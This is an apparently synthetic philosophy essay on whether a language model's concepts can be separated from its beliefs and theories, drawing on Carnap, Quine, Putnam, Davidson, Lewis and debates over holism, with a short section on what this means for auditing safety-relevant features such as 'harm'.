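# Whether the Concepts of a Language Model Can Be Separated from Its Theories

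## What would it mean to separate a model's concepts from its theories?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the next word. It learns to use words such as "whale" and "force" from the same sentences, and by the same process, as it learns many claims about whales and forces. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's concepts are separate from the person's beliefs. This disagreement now matters in practice to researchers who study the internal workings of language models, because they would like to identify a model's concepts and judge how good those concepts are without also having to judge all the claims it has learned.

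### How a model comes to have concepts at all

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training changes the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input, so they vary with the input.

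Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how language models are trained. Software first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The network uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for each possible next token, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", a well-trained network might give "be" the highest probability. A loss function measures how badly the network predicted the actual next token, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Training on trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample prompts with good responses, and on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

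Nobody programs a definition of "whale", or the fact that whales are mammals, into a language model. Engineers choose the architecture, the text and the loss function, and the model learns the rest by being trained to predict text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why something like concepts should emerge anyway. If telling passages about the Golden Gate Bridge from passages about the Brooklyn Bridge improves the network's predictions, training pushes it to draw that distinction. Training also pushes it to continue "San Francisco's famous bridge is painted" with the right colour, so it learns facts along with distinctions. Researchers therefore have no specification of a model's concept of a whale, and must infer it from the model's outputs and the numbers inside it.

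Researchers have several ways to study those numbers. A probe is a simple model trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In an intervention, researchers change activations or weights to see how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features out of a very large number. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to some recognisable property.

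### Concepts, propositions, beliefs and theories

A concept is a unit of thought or representation that applies to things or kinds of thing and can recur in many beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) introduces concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. For example, the concept of a whale is part of both the thought that whales are large and the thought that whales sing. The concept by itself is neither true nor false, unlike a proposition, which is what a complete statement expresses.

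The difference matters to anyone who reads a machine's internal states. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system with the concepts *kill* and *humans* both active could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. A list of active concepts would be the same in either case.

A belief is a state in which a system takes a proposition to be true. A system can have a belief without using it, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers places the counterpart of such a standing belief in a network's weights, and the counterpart of a momentary judgement in its activations. Some philosophers object to attributing beliefs to something that may have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by using a wider notion that does not require a mind, under which a thermostat plausibly represents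 the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. "Belief" here has that wider sense. The notion also seems useful, since Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that highly capable models are well described as having beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better the more capable the model is.

A theory is a connected set of general beliefs that a system uses to predict and explain, whether or not anyone states it. Children have theories in this sense. Even they tend to say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon would still be a dog, and some psychologists think they have a simple theory of biology in which an animal's kind doesn't depend on its looks.

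### Do two people who disagree about whales share a concept?

Suppose Ruth believes whales are fish and Omar believes they are mammals. Each belief belongs to a small theory. Ruth expects a whale to have gills and lay eggs, while Omar expects it to have lungs, come up for air and suckle its calf. Yet when they see the same spout of water, both point at it and say "whale".

The natural description is that they share a concept and disagree about the animal, so one of them is wrong. But Ruth might use "fish" to mean any animal that lives in the sea. Then both statements are true, and she and Omar differ over a word. Or they might mean different things by "whale". If Ruth's meaning includes being a gilled creature and Omar's includes being a mammal, they have two concepts that happen to prompt the same exclamation on the cliff.

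In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil counted as fish oil. James Maurice, an inspector of fish oil, had demanded fees from the merchant Samuel Judd for inspecting three casks of whale oil. Judd refused to pay because, he argued, whales are not fish, and a distinguished naturalist testified for him. The jury found for Maurice in fifteen minutes. According to Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, the jurors did not question that whales are mammals. They followed an established use of "fish" for sea creatures, so an error about whale anatomy cannot explain the verdict.

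Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña compare the 1818 verdict on "fish" with two other cases. Doctors in the past pronounced people dead who could still have revived. Those doctors were wrong, because "dead" already meant an irreversible condition, and its meaning stayed the same when the theory of death changed. In 1893, by contrast, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for import duties, although everyone in the dispute accepted that botanists class them as fruit. The ruling followed culinary usage, which people still follow today, so it does not look like a mistake about tomatoes. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think that "fish" in 1818 resembled "dead" in some ways and "fruit" in others, and that this is why the verdict still seems both wrong and defensible.

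The same split occurs outside courtrooms. Souza and Begossi (2007), in *Whales, dolphins or fishes?*, showed unlabelled pictures of whales and dolphins to 70 fishers on the coast of São Paulo State in Brazil. When the fishers gave a whale a general name, it was almost always "baleia". But they disagreed about whether whales are fish, giving 26 answers that they are fish, 20 that they are mammals, and another 14 that said only that they are not fish. The most common reason for "fish" was that the animals live in the sea. Some fishers had learned from television that whales and dolphins are mammals but still called them fish because their elders did. The shared name is decent evidence that the fishers were referring to the same animals, but it doesn't show how many of the 26 answers expressed a false belief and how many were correct because they used "fish" in a wider sense.

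It would help to know more about what each fisher believed. Chalmers's essay *Verbal Disputes* makes the general point that the disputed sentence alone never shows whether a dispute is about words. Two people who agree on exactly how a squirrel moved, but still argue over whether a man "went around" it, may be arguing about what "around" means. If they agreed on less, the same sentence could start an argument about how the squirrel moved. Likewise, if Ruth accepts that whales have lungs, warm blood and milk but still calls them fish, her dispute with Omar is probably verbal, whereas if she insists that whales have gills, they disagree about the animals themselves.

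### Separability in identity, in measurement and in learning

Two language models could take the place of Ruth and Omar, one trained on English books from before 1758, when Linnaeus stopped classifying whales as fish, and the other on modern encyclopaedias. Both might write fluently about spouts, blubber and harpoons, but after "The whale is a kind of", the first might favour "fish" and the second "mammal". Asking whether their concept of a whale can be separated from their theories about whales could mean any of three things.

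A concept is separable in identity from a theory if it could stay the same while the theory changed. Suppose a state counts as a concept of whales because it is connected to actual whales, in this case through the sailors and naturalists who wrote the books. Then both models have the same concept, and the one trained on the older library just has a worse theory. Atomists hold roughly this view. They think a concept could have its content whatever else its owner believed. Holists think the meaning of a term depends on all, or very many, of the beliefs and inferences that involve it, so on their view the two models have different concepts.

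A concept is separable in measurement if a researcher can find and assess it without first settling what the system believes. The Brazilian pictures suggest that this is possible up to a point, since the fishers gave the animals much the same names whatever they thought about fish. For the two models, a researcher could collect passages about whales and passages about other things, then look in each network for a pattern of activations associated with the whale passages. The researcher could do this without knowing whether either model believes that whales have gills.

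However, it requires the researcher to decide what counts as a whale. Dupré observes in *Are Whales Fish?* that ordinary speakers exclude dolphins because they are too small. This exclusion makes no biological sense, because dolphins are more closely related to the toothed whales than the toothed whales are to the baleen whales. The researcher has to put passages about dolphins in one pile or the other, and relies on their own theory of whales to choose.

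Psychologists who measure human concepts also encounter the beliefs of the people they study. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count how many variants of a concept people attach to a single common word. In the first experiment, participants judged, for instance, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. In the second, they answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" A statistical model then grouped people who answered similarly. For each of ten animals, the first experiment yielded between 5 and 13 groups, and the second between 6 and 11. Random answering does not explain these groups, because people repeated their own judgements 88% of the time in the first experiment but agreed with one another only about half the time.

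An answer to "Is a finch smart?" seems to express a belief about finches. Marti and colleagues concede that people may have differed over what "smart" and the other adjectives mean, but reply that, on several theories of concepts, a word's meaning depends on the features people associate with it. The reply is fair if one of those theories is right. An atomist could accept all the study's results and say that it counted different opinions about finches.

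Separability in learning holds if a system can acquire the concept before the theory, or without ever acquiring the theory. Dupré reports that his four-year-old son used "whale" and "fish" quite competently, and remarks that children reliably have to be taught that whales are not fish. This suggests that a child can learn the concept of a whale without learning the zoology. But one child is weak evidence, and he presumably believed other things about whales, such as that they are enormous, so the example is little evidence that a child can learn the concept without any theory at all. Researchers can test this more directly in a network, because they can save copies of it, called checkpoints, at successive points in training. They could look for a checkpoint that already distinguishes passages about whales from other passages but is still inconsistent about whether whales are fish or mammals.

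Concepts may be separable from theories in one of these senses but not in another. The child may learn "whale" years before any biology, and a holist can grant this while holding that the biology later replaces his concept with a new one. His concept would then be separable in learning but not in identity. A concept can also be separable in identity but not in measurement. Ruth and Omar may well share one concept of a whale, but somebody who has only a transcript of their argument will have to ask about lungs and gills to find that out.

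### What an auditor needs to know

These distinctions matter to people who check models for dangerous tendencies. *From Stories to Features* (2026) is a recent example of the tools they might use. It covers 1,036 concepts relevant to safety, including honesty and deception, in six language models. For each concept, the researchers generated synthetic stories about it and about its opposite. They took the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets as the feature for that concept. The features detected their concepts in chat dialogues and web text, and adding them to the activations changed how the models behaved.

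That is good evidence that the features respond to what the stories portrayed. An auditor who finds a feature labelled "harm" still has to check whether the model applies it where people would apply the word.

A label can mislead. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) describes internal axes in the language model Gemma 2 9B that researchers labelled by reading the ten answers most closely aligned with each. They labelled one axis "Identity Theft", but its negative end was associated with bomb making. A label can also cover only a fragment of a concept. *AlignSAE* (2025) found that an ordinary sparse autoencoder spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of features.

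People also don't share a single concept of harm that could serve as the standard. In *PluriHarms* (2026), prompts involving direct dangers such as child harm or self-harm received higher harmfulness ratings, while those involving psychological and social harm received lower ones. *PluriHarms* also stresses how much these judgements depend on the rater's perspective. If a model's "harm" feature doesn't activate in response to an insult, the model may have failed to learn the human concept, or it may have learned a concept that some people hold.

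Wrong answers raise the same difficulty. Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief when it stably gives the same wrong answer. That is often the sensible reading, but the model may instead have a different concept. Suppose a model keeps saying that a patient came to no harm when a clinic lost her test results. It may have the ordinary concept of harm and falsely believe that she never worried about them. Or its concept may cover only bodily injury, in which case its answer is correct given that concept. Telling the model about her sleepless nights should change its answer if it had a false belief, but will make no difference if its concept is narrower. In that case, the model will also give similar answers about other harms that aren't physical.

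Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must align the concepts with which they understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) gives this argument some formal support. It shows that a program that infers what a person wants from what the person does can go systematically wrong about the person's values if it ignores the concepts the person is using. For instance, if someone walks past a short cut because they never saw it as a path, the program may infer that they dislike it. The paper's remedy, though, is to infer concepts and values jointly. If concepts are equally hard to separate from beliefs, an auditor cannot certify a model's concept of harm before turning to its opinions about harm.

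## Can the meaning of a word be separated from beliefs about the thing?

An auditor could work out what a model means by "harm" before examining its opinions about harm if the sentences it accepts fell into those that give the word's meaning and those that state facts about harm. Philosophers call the first kind analytic and the second synthetic. An analytic sentence is true because of what its words mean, as "No bachelor is married" seems to be. A synthetic sentence, such as "Some bachelors own boats", is true or false partly because of how the world is. If this division is real, a speaker's concepts can be read from the analytic sentences and the speaker's theories from the synthetic ones.

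### Carnap's meaning postulates

Rudolf Carnap was one of the logical empiricists, who held that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. To explain why logic and mathematics nevertheless seem certain, they argued that such truths depend on meaning alone. In *Meaning Postulates*, Carnap (1952) showed how to separate truths of meaning from truths of fact in a language that a logician constructs.

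He began with two sentences. "Fido is black or Fido is not black" is true whatever "Fido" and "black" mean, because of the logical words "or" and "not". The truth of "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married" also depends on the meanings of "bachelor" and "married". Anyone who understands either sentence can tell that it is true without examining the dog or the man.

Carnap used the notion of a state-description, which is a complete list saying of each basic statement whether it is true or false. If a language has only the name "Jack" and the words "bachelor" and "married", it has four state-descriptions, because Jack can be both, neither, or just one of the two. A logical truth holds in all of them. The sentence about Jack does not, since it is false in the state-description where he is a married bachelor, and logic alone doesn't exclude that combination. Carnap therefore added a meaning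 postulate:

(x)(Bx ⊃ ¬Mx)

In words, if something is a bachelor, it is not married. The postulate removes the unwanted state-description. A sentence is then analytic if it holds in every remaining state-description, or equivalently if the postulates logically imply it. The same method works for relations. For example, we can postulate that if a is warmer than b and b is warmer than c, then a is warmer than c, and that nothing is warmer than itself. Together these postulates imply that two things can't each be warmer than the other.

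Carnap held that the logician's choice of which postulates to include is "not a matter of knowledge but of decision". Suppose the logician wants a word for ravens. He can include a postulate that all ravens are black, which makes being black part of the word's meaning. If he leaves it out, he may still be certain that all ravens are black, but a white raven would not contradict what he means by the word.

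In such a language, meaning and belief are fully separate. Ruth and Omar could use "whale" under the same postulates and disagree only about the facts. But Carnap offered his method for constructed languages, and thought natural languages posed problems of an entirely different kind. Nobody decides whether "whale" implies "mammal" in English or in a language model.

### Quine's circle

W. V. Quine, an American philosopher and logician, had already argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that philosophers could not explain what "analytic" means, and Carnap was partly replying to him. Quine accepted logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". His objection concerned statements such as "No bachelor is married". This becomes a logical truth only when someone replaces "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so a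 defender of analyticity has to explain what makes two expressions synonymous.

Definitions usually don't explain what makes two expressions synonymous. A lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions alike. Quine allowed an exception for someone who introduces a new symbol purely as an abbreviation.

Another idea is that two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that only describes which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" then pass this test, though they plainly differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" to the language brings out the difference, since bachelors are necessarily unmarried men, but creatures with hearts do not necessarily have kidneys. Quine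 objected that this argument is nearly circular, because "necessarily" is meant to apply here only to analytic truths, so nobody can understand it without already understanding "analytic".

Quine also considered the kind of rules that Carnap lays down for constructed languages. A logician can list some sentences and call them analytic, but the list does not explain what distinguishes them from other true sentences. In the 1961 edition Quine added that asking which truths of a language are its postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points, since a place is a starting point only for a particular journey.

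Carnap can reply that he claimed only to choose postulates for a language, not to discover them in it. This seems a fair defence of his project, but it doesn't help with a language that people, or a neural network, have learned without choosing postulates.

### Why experience does not test beliefs one at a time

Many empiricists thought they could explain synonymy another way. They held that the meaning of a statement is how experience would confirm or disconfirm it. Two statements would then be synonymous if the same experiences counted for and against both, and a statement would be analytic if every possible experience confirmed it.

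Quine answered that we test statements against experience in groups, not one at a time. Suppose Ruth expects to see gills when a whale is dissected, but sees lungs. Her expectation rested on several beliefs, including that whales are fish, that all fish have gills and no lungs, and that the carcass is a whale. She now knows that at least one of these beliefs is false, but not which. She could conclude that whales aren't fish, that some fish have lungs (as lungfish do), or that somebody has brought in the wrong carcass.

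Quine concluded that people can keep any statement if they change enough others, and that "no statement is immune to revision". He applied this even to logic, noting a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is either true or not true. In practice people prefer small changes, so if they find no brick houses on Elm Street, they give up the belief that there are some and don't revise the laws of physics. But for Quine the belief about Elm Street and the laws of physics differ only in how readily people would revise them.

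Quine accepted that truth depends on both language and fact. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" meant "begat". But he denied that anyone could divide the truth of each separate statement into a part due to language and a part due to fact. If he is right, a model's acceptance of "Whales are mammals" doesn't by itself show how much comes from its concept of a whale and how much from its beliefs about zoology.

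### Not believing and not understanding

Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) rejects both of Quine's arguments. They objected that he demanded a kind of definition that hardly any word has. Nobody can strictly define "morally wrong", for example, without using a related expression such as "blameworthy", but we don't conclude that moral words are meaningless. They also thought Quine's position had worse consequences than he admitted. If it makes no sense to say that two sentences mean the same, it is hard to see how a translation could be correct, or how a sentence could mean anything.

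They then explained the disputed notion informally by imagining two conversations. In one, a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. In the other, he says that the three-year-old is an adult. Both times he insists that he is speaking literally. We don't believe the first claim, but the child could change our minds by explaining the theory and answering questions about it. The second claim leaves us unsure what the man is saying, and whatever creature he showed us, we would at most learn what he had meant. The difference between disbelieving someone and failing to understand him lies outside Quine's circle of definitions.

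Grice and Strawson accepted that people might give up any sentence, but they distinguished deciding that the sentence was false all along from starting to use its words in a new sense. For example, people after the 1818 verdict could have stopped calling whales fish because the jurors' wider use of "fish" died out, without changing any belief about whales. Grice and Strawson also proposed repairing the empiricist account of synonymy by counting two statements as synonymous if, given the same assumptions about everything else, the same experiences confirm both to the same degree.

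They rely partly on the fact that philosophers largely agree about which new sentences to call analytic. Pigden objects in *Two Dogmatists* that people can agree on a distinction that doesn't reflect a real difference, for instance because they have put several unrelated kinds of sentence under one label. The example of the three-year-old seems better evidence, because it relies on a reaction people have without philosophical training.

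Later defenders have made narrower claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Paul Boghossian gave up the idea that meaning alone makes a sentence true, but still held that grasping the meaning of an analytic sentence is enough to justify believing it.

Still, the three-year-old adult is an extreme case. If Ruth says that whales have gills, we think she is mistaken, but if she says that they have feathers and nest in trees, we wonder what she means by "whale". For many claims between these two, neither reaction is clearly right. Grice and Strawson conceded that it may sometimes be pointless to ask whether a change of view is a change of concept, particularly in science. Such cases are hard for an auditor to classify, and "harm" is likely to produce them because it is probably more like "whale" than like "bachelor".

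### Putnam on bachelors and energy

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thought the answer depends on the word. According to Shapiro's *Changing the subject* (2018), Putnam held in 1962 that Quine was wrong to deny the analytic-synthetic distinction but right that it has no significant role in philosophy or in science, except perhaps linguistics.

For Putnam, "bachelor" has a single criterion. People tell whether a man is a bachelor by finding out whether he has ever married, and they know no other law about bachelors that holds without exception, so no discovery could give them a reason to replace the criterion with another law. Putnam considers "All bachelors are unmarried" analytic but trivial.

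"Energy" is different because it occurs in many laws. Physicists once took the kinetic energy of a body to be ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, and might well have called this a definition. According to relativity, the kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This expands to ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …, so the old formula is very accurate at low speeds but not exactly true. If the old formula had been a definition, Einstein would have given the name "kinetic energy" to a different quantity. It is more natural to say that he discovered something about energy, since physicists still held that energy is conserved and that doing work on a body can increase it. Putnam called "energy" a law-cluster concept, which scientists can keep while giving up any one law in the cluster.

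Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible*, made a similar point about everyday names of kinds. A lemon that never turned yellow would still be a lemon. This counts against the traditional view, on which a list of properties defines "lemon" and it is analytic that lemons have each of them. Few general names have an explicit definition of the kind "bachelor" has.

This leaves Putnam close to Quine on evidence. Mueller explains in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction* that both men thought evidence bears on many beliefs together and that no belief is permanently safe from revision. Quine concluded that all statements have the same status, but Putnam thought scientists still have to distinguish what they take for granted in an inquiry from what they are testing. A statement can be taken for granted in one inquiry and tested in another without changing its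 meaning. Someone studying a model's concept of a whale could likewise hold some of the model's beliefs about whales fixed while testing others, without having to claim that the fixed ones define the word.

### Davidson's sailing companion

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) discussed radical interpretation, in which an interpreter tries to understand a speaker, starting with no dictionary and no knowledge of what the speaker believes. The interpreter may be able to tell that the speaker holds a sentence true. But people hold sentences true partly because of what they mean by them and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter observes only the combined result.

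In an example from Donald Davidson, you and a companion see a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, and they differ mainly in that a ketch's smaller rear mast stands in front of the rudder and a yawl's stands behind it. Your companion may have misjudged the position of the mast and formed a false belief. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably saw the mast correctly and uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch.

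You could ask him where the rear mast stands on a yawl. If he puts it in front of the rudder, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently. But his answer is one more sentence he holds true, and to interpret it you have to assume that he means the usual things by "mast" and "rudder". More questions can make one reading much more likely than the other, but you can never work out his meanings without assuming something about his beliefs.

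Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which an interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. The interpreter pairs the speaker's sentences with the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true, and allows for errors that have a good explanation, such as fog blocking the speaker's view. Davidson thought charity was unavoidable, because an interpreter cannot identify any particular belief as a mistake unless the two people agree about a great deal. For example, you can tell that your companion is wrong about a yawl only because you both know so much about boats.

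The same reasoning made Davidson suspicious of claims that other cultures or past scientists had radically different concepts. He imagined a minister who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of emotions. They might use the new phrases just as they used the old words, so the change in vocabulary doesn't show whether their concepts have changed. He concluded that when others think differently from us, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us" to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than their concepts.

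Davidson also held that there is no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. The yawl example gives only limited support to this stronger claim, because evidence can favour one reading without proving it. Davidson himself thought one reading was more plausible if the speaker had good eyesight and a clear view.

In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis gave the interpreter far more evidence. He imagined someone who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis's principle of charity is also different. The interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led, whether or not those beliefs are true. If Karl had read only books from before 1758, for example, the interpreter should expect him to believe that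 whales are fish.

Researchers who study a language model are closer to Lewis's interpreter than to Davidson's, since they can read every weight and activation. But in Lewis's account, the interpreter still needs charity and other principles to get from the physical facts about Karl to what he believes and what his words mean, and must work out both together. Access to all of a network's numbers doesn't by itself remove the need for such principles.

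### The trouble with letting every belief count

After Quine and Davidson made it hard to separate meaning from belief, some philosophers embraced holism. In the strict form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes, a change in the meaning of one word changes the meanings of all the others. Suppose that the meaning of "squirrel" is its conceptual role, the pattern of inferences that people make with it, such as that a squirrel is an animal. Inferences also connect "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and such chains connect every word in the language to every other. Another form of holism, which philosophers usually associate with language models, identifies a word's meaning with its distribution among other words in a body of text.

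Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, two American philosophers, argued that this has absurd results. Suppose someone used to accept "Dogs are good pets" and now rejects it. On a strict holist view, "dog" and "pet" have changed their meanings for her, so she has not really changed her mind, because there is no single proposition that she first believed and then gave up. Ruth and Omar don't disagree about whales either, because they mean different things by the word. Only a listener who already shares all of a speaker's beliefs can fully understand her, and that listener has nothing to learn from her. Psychologists cannot say what people usually do when they are thirsty and believe there is a glass of water in front of them, because no two people share exactly that belief.

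Holism also seems to conflict with the way people build complex meanings from simpler ones. Someone who hears that an animal is a pet fish can infer that it probably weighs less than three ounces. They couldn't infer this just from its being a pet or just from its being a fish, so the inferences that go with "pet fish" don't seem to come from those that go with "pet" and "fish". Ned Block, who defends a form of holism, replied that "if it's a fish, it weighs less than three ounces" can itself be one of the inferences that go with "pet". A holist has no reason to exclude it, so the objection works only against someone who already rejects holism.

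The objections about disagreement and changing one's mind are harder to answer. They do not refute holism outright, but most people are far more confident that they have sometimes changed their minds than they are in any theory of meaning.

### Fodor's atomism and the step from "some" to "all"

Fodor preferred atomism. On his account, a state is the concept of a whale because of its causal connection to whales, whatever else its owner believes. This account has difficulty explaining mistakes. If a basking shark seen through spray also makes a sailor think "whale", his concept would seem to cover both whales and basking sharks in spray, and he would have made no mistake. Fodor replied that sharks prompt the thought only because whales do, whereas whales would still prompt it if sharks did not.

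According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Fodor's proposal nor its rivals have convincingly solved this problem. Some critics think we can't tell a speaker's errors from correct uses without considering the speaker's other beliefs, which would mean giving up atomism. A causal account also suits "cat" and "red" better than "unless" or "quickly", because people don't learn "unless" by encountering examples of it.

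Molecularism is the intermediate view that only some beliefs or inferences fix the meaning of a word. The meaning of "kill", for instance, might depend on "cause" and "die", but not on anyone's opinions about famous murders. Holists often argue against it by saying that some of a word's inferences must be part of its meaning, and that if some are, then all are. They draw on Quine to support the second claim, arguing that without an analytic-synthetic distinction, nothing separates the inferences that fix a word's meaning from all the others.

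Fodor and Lepore agreed that molecularism is unstable, but they drew the opposite conclusion. If there is no principled way to include only some inferences in a word's meaning, the safest course is to include none. So the lack of a dividing line doesn't favour holism over atomism.

The step from "some" to "all" is also doubtful. Even if no sharp line separates the beliefs that affect meaning from the rest, it doesn't follow that all beliefs affect it. There is no sharp line between tall people and the rest either, and not everybody is tall. And even if all of a speaker's beliefs help determine what a word means, changing one belief need not change the meaning, just as one voter switching sides usually doesn't change who wins an election. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a holist must also assume that every difference in what determines meaning produces a difference in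 meaning, and justifying that assumption would take a substantial theory of meaning. If the assumption is false, Omar could learn a great deal about whales and keep the same concept, much as physicists kept the concept of energy.

### How holists reply

Many holists say that people with different beliefs can mean very similar things by a word, even if they never mean exactly the same thing. Others, such as Block, divide a word's meaning into a wide meaning, which is what the word refers to, and a narrow meaning, which is the set of inferences a person makes with it. Ruth and Omar can disagree about whales because their word "whale" has the same wide meaning, and the difference in narrow meaning helps explain why only Ruth expects whales to have gills. Fodor and Lepore asked what links the two parts. Without a link, a word could have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four.

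Akeel Bilgrami argued that which beliefs count towards a word's meaning depends on the conversation. When someone offers you sugar for your coffee, the only beliefs that affect what either of you means by "sugar" are ones you almost certainly share, such as that sugar is sweet. This works less well when two people disagree about something relevant to the conversation. If the disputed belief counts towards the meaning, they mean different things by the word and don't really disagree. Bilgrami leaves the belief out, but then the meaning is less useful for explaining why they behave differently.

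Robert Brandom suggested that a word's meaning depends on the inferences a community endorses, or those people ought to make, rather than those an individual happens to make. Ruth can then share a meaning with Omar and still be wrong. But if the experts' beliefs determine the meaning, a strict holist has to say that it changes whenever the experts learn something, which they do every day. Meaning is more stable if it depends on the inferences people ought to make, but that account is of little use to a philosopher such as Block, who became a holist to explain what individuals actually think and do.

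### What the views imply for separability

Atomists hold that a concept's identity does not depend on theories, while strict holists hold that even a small difference in belief gives two people different concepts. In Carnap's constructed languages, a concept stays the same through any change of belief that leaves the language's postulates unchanged. For Putnam, the answer depends on the word. The meaning of "bachelor" depends on one criterion, while "energy" can keep its meaning when any single law about energy is given up, though presumably not when all of them are given up at once. Quine would reject the question because he thought nobody had made clear what makes two expressions the same in meaning.

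Even if atomism is true, we may not be able to measure concepts separately from beliefs. To know whether a sailor's concept covers only whales, we still have to find out which of his uses of the word were mistakes, and the obvious way is to ask what he believed at the time. Carnap's logician can state the meanings first only because he chose them, while for Davidson and Lewis an interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together.

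Most of these views, including strict holism, allow some separability in learning. An atomist can say that a child has the concept of a whale before he knows any zoology. On Putnam's account, a child could learn "bachelor" from its one criterion but could hardly acquire the concept of energy without learning some physics. Davidson's view also limits separability, because nobody could credit a child with a concept of whales unless the child already had many true beliefs, for instance about animals and the sea.

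## How do philosophers distinguish grounding a word from building a theory with it?

Grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the things in the world that it is about. A child can learn "whale" this way, from people who use the word when a whale is in view. Theory construction means introducing or refining terms by the part they play in a set of general claims. Nobody can point at energy, and physicists explain the word by stating laws in which it occurs. No single text contrasts these two ways of giving a word its meaning under these names, so this section draws the distinction from several texts, most of them written for other purposes.

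### New words defined by their roles

David Lewis gave the standard account of theory construction in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He considers a scientist who proposes a theory containing words that nobody has used before, which he calls T-terms. Every other word in the theory is an O-term, a word people already understood when the theory was proposed. O-terms include "because" and the vocabulary of mathematics, and the "O" does not stand for "observational".

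The theory is then a single long sentence, T(t), where t stands for the new terms and everything else is old vocabulary. Two further sentences come from it:

Ramsey sentence: ∃x T(x)

Carnap sentence: ∃x T(x) ⊃ T(t)

The Ramsey sentence replaces a theory's new terms, such as "t", with variables and says only that something plays the role the theory describes. The Carnap sentence says that if anything plays that role, t does.

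*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) illustrates this with a country-house murder. A detective tells the guests how X, Y and Z killed Mr Body, using the letters as though everyone knew whom they named. Suppose his whole story were "Y set a time bomb in the attic, and when it went off, X fired three shots into the study." Its Ramsey sentence is "Somebody set a time bomb in the attic, and when it went off, somebody fired three shots into the study." Its Carnap sentence is "If somebody set the bomb and somebody fired the shots, then Y set the bomb and X fired the shots."

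The two sentences together are equivalent to the story. If the story is true, then somebody did these things, so the Ramsey sentence is true. The Carnap sentence is also true, because its "then" part is the story. Conversely, the Ramsey sentence is the "if" part of the Carnap sentence, so anyone who accepts both sentences must accept the story.

Suppose the guests learn that Peacock alone set the bomb and Plum alone fired the shots. They have to conclude that Y is Peacock and X is Plum. Lewis thought scientists identify things in the same way. A biologist might introduce a hormone as whatever substance a certain gland secretes to regulate a certain reaction. If biochemists later find that one compound alone does this, it follows that the hormone is that compound.

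### Why Carnap thought this separates fact from meaning

Rudolf Carnap presented the distinction in a 1959 lecture, which Psillos (2000) published with an introduction in *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had invented the Ramsey sentence thirty years earlier. Carnap reinvented it in 1955 and only later found the passage in his copy of Ramsey's book, underlined in his own hand.

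He wanted to answer an objection from Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, who doubted that anyone could divide the laws of physics into a part that gives the meaning of their terms and a part that states facts. We learn what "electromagnetic field" means from these laws, since nobody can teach us by pointing at one. The laws also state facts, which is why a physicist predicts tomorrow's weather better than someone who only knows what rain clouds look like.

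Carnap's answer was that the Ramsey sentence states the facts. It implies every statement in the old vocabulary that the full theory implies, and it can't tell us what the new terms mean because it doesn't contain them. The Carnap sentence gives the meaning. To show that it states no facts, Carnap replaced its new terms with variables too:

∃y (∃x T(x) ⊃ T(y))

This is true no matter what the world is like. If something plays the role, y can be that thing, which makes both parts of the conditional true. If nothing plays it, the "if" part is false and the conditional is true whatever y is. A guest who hears only the Carnap sentence therefore learns nothing about how Mr Body died.

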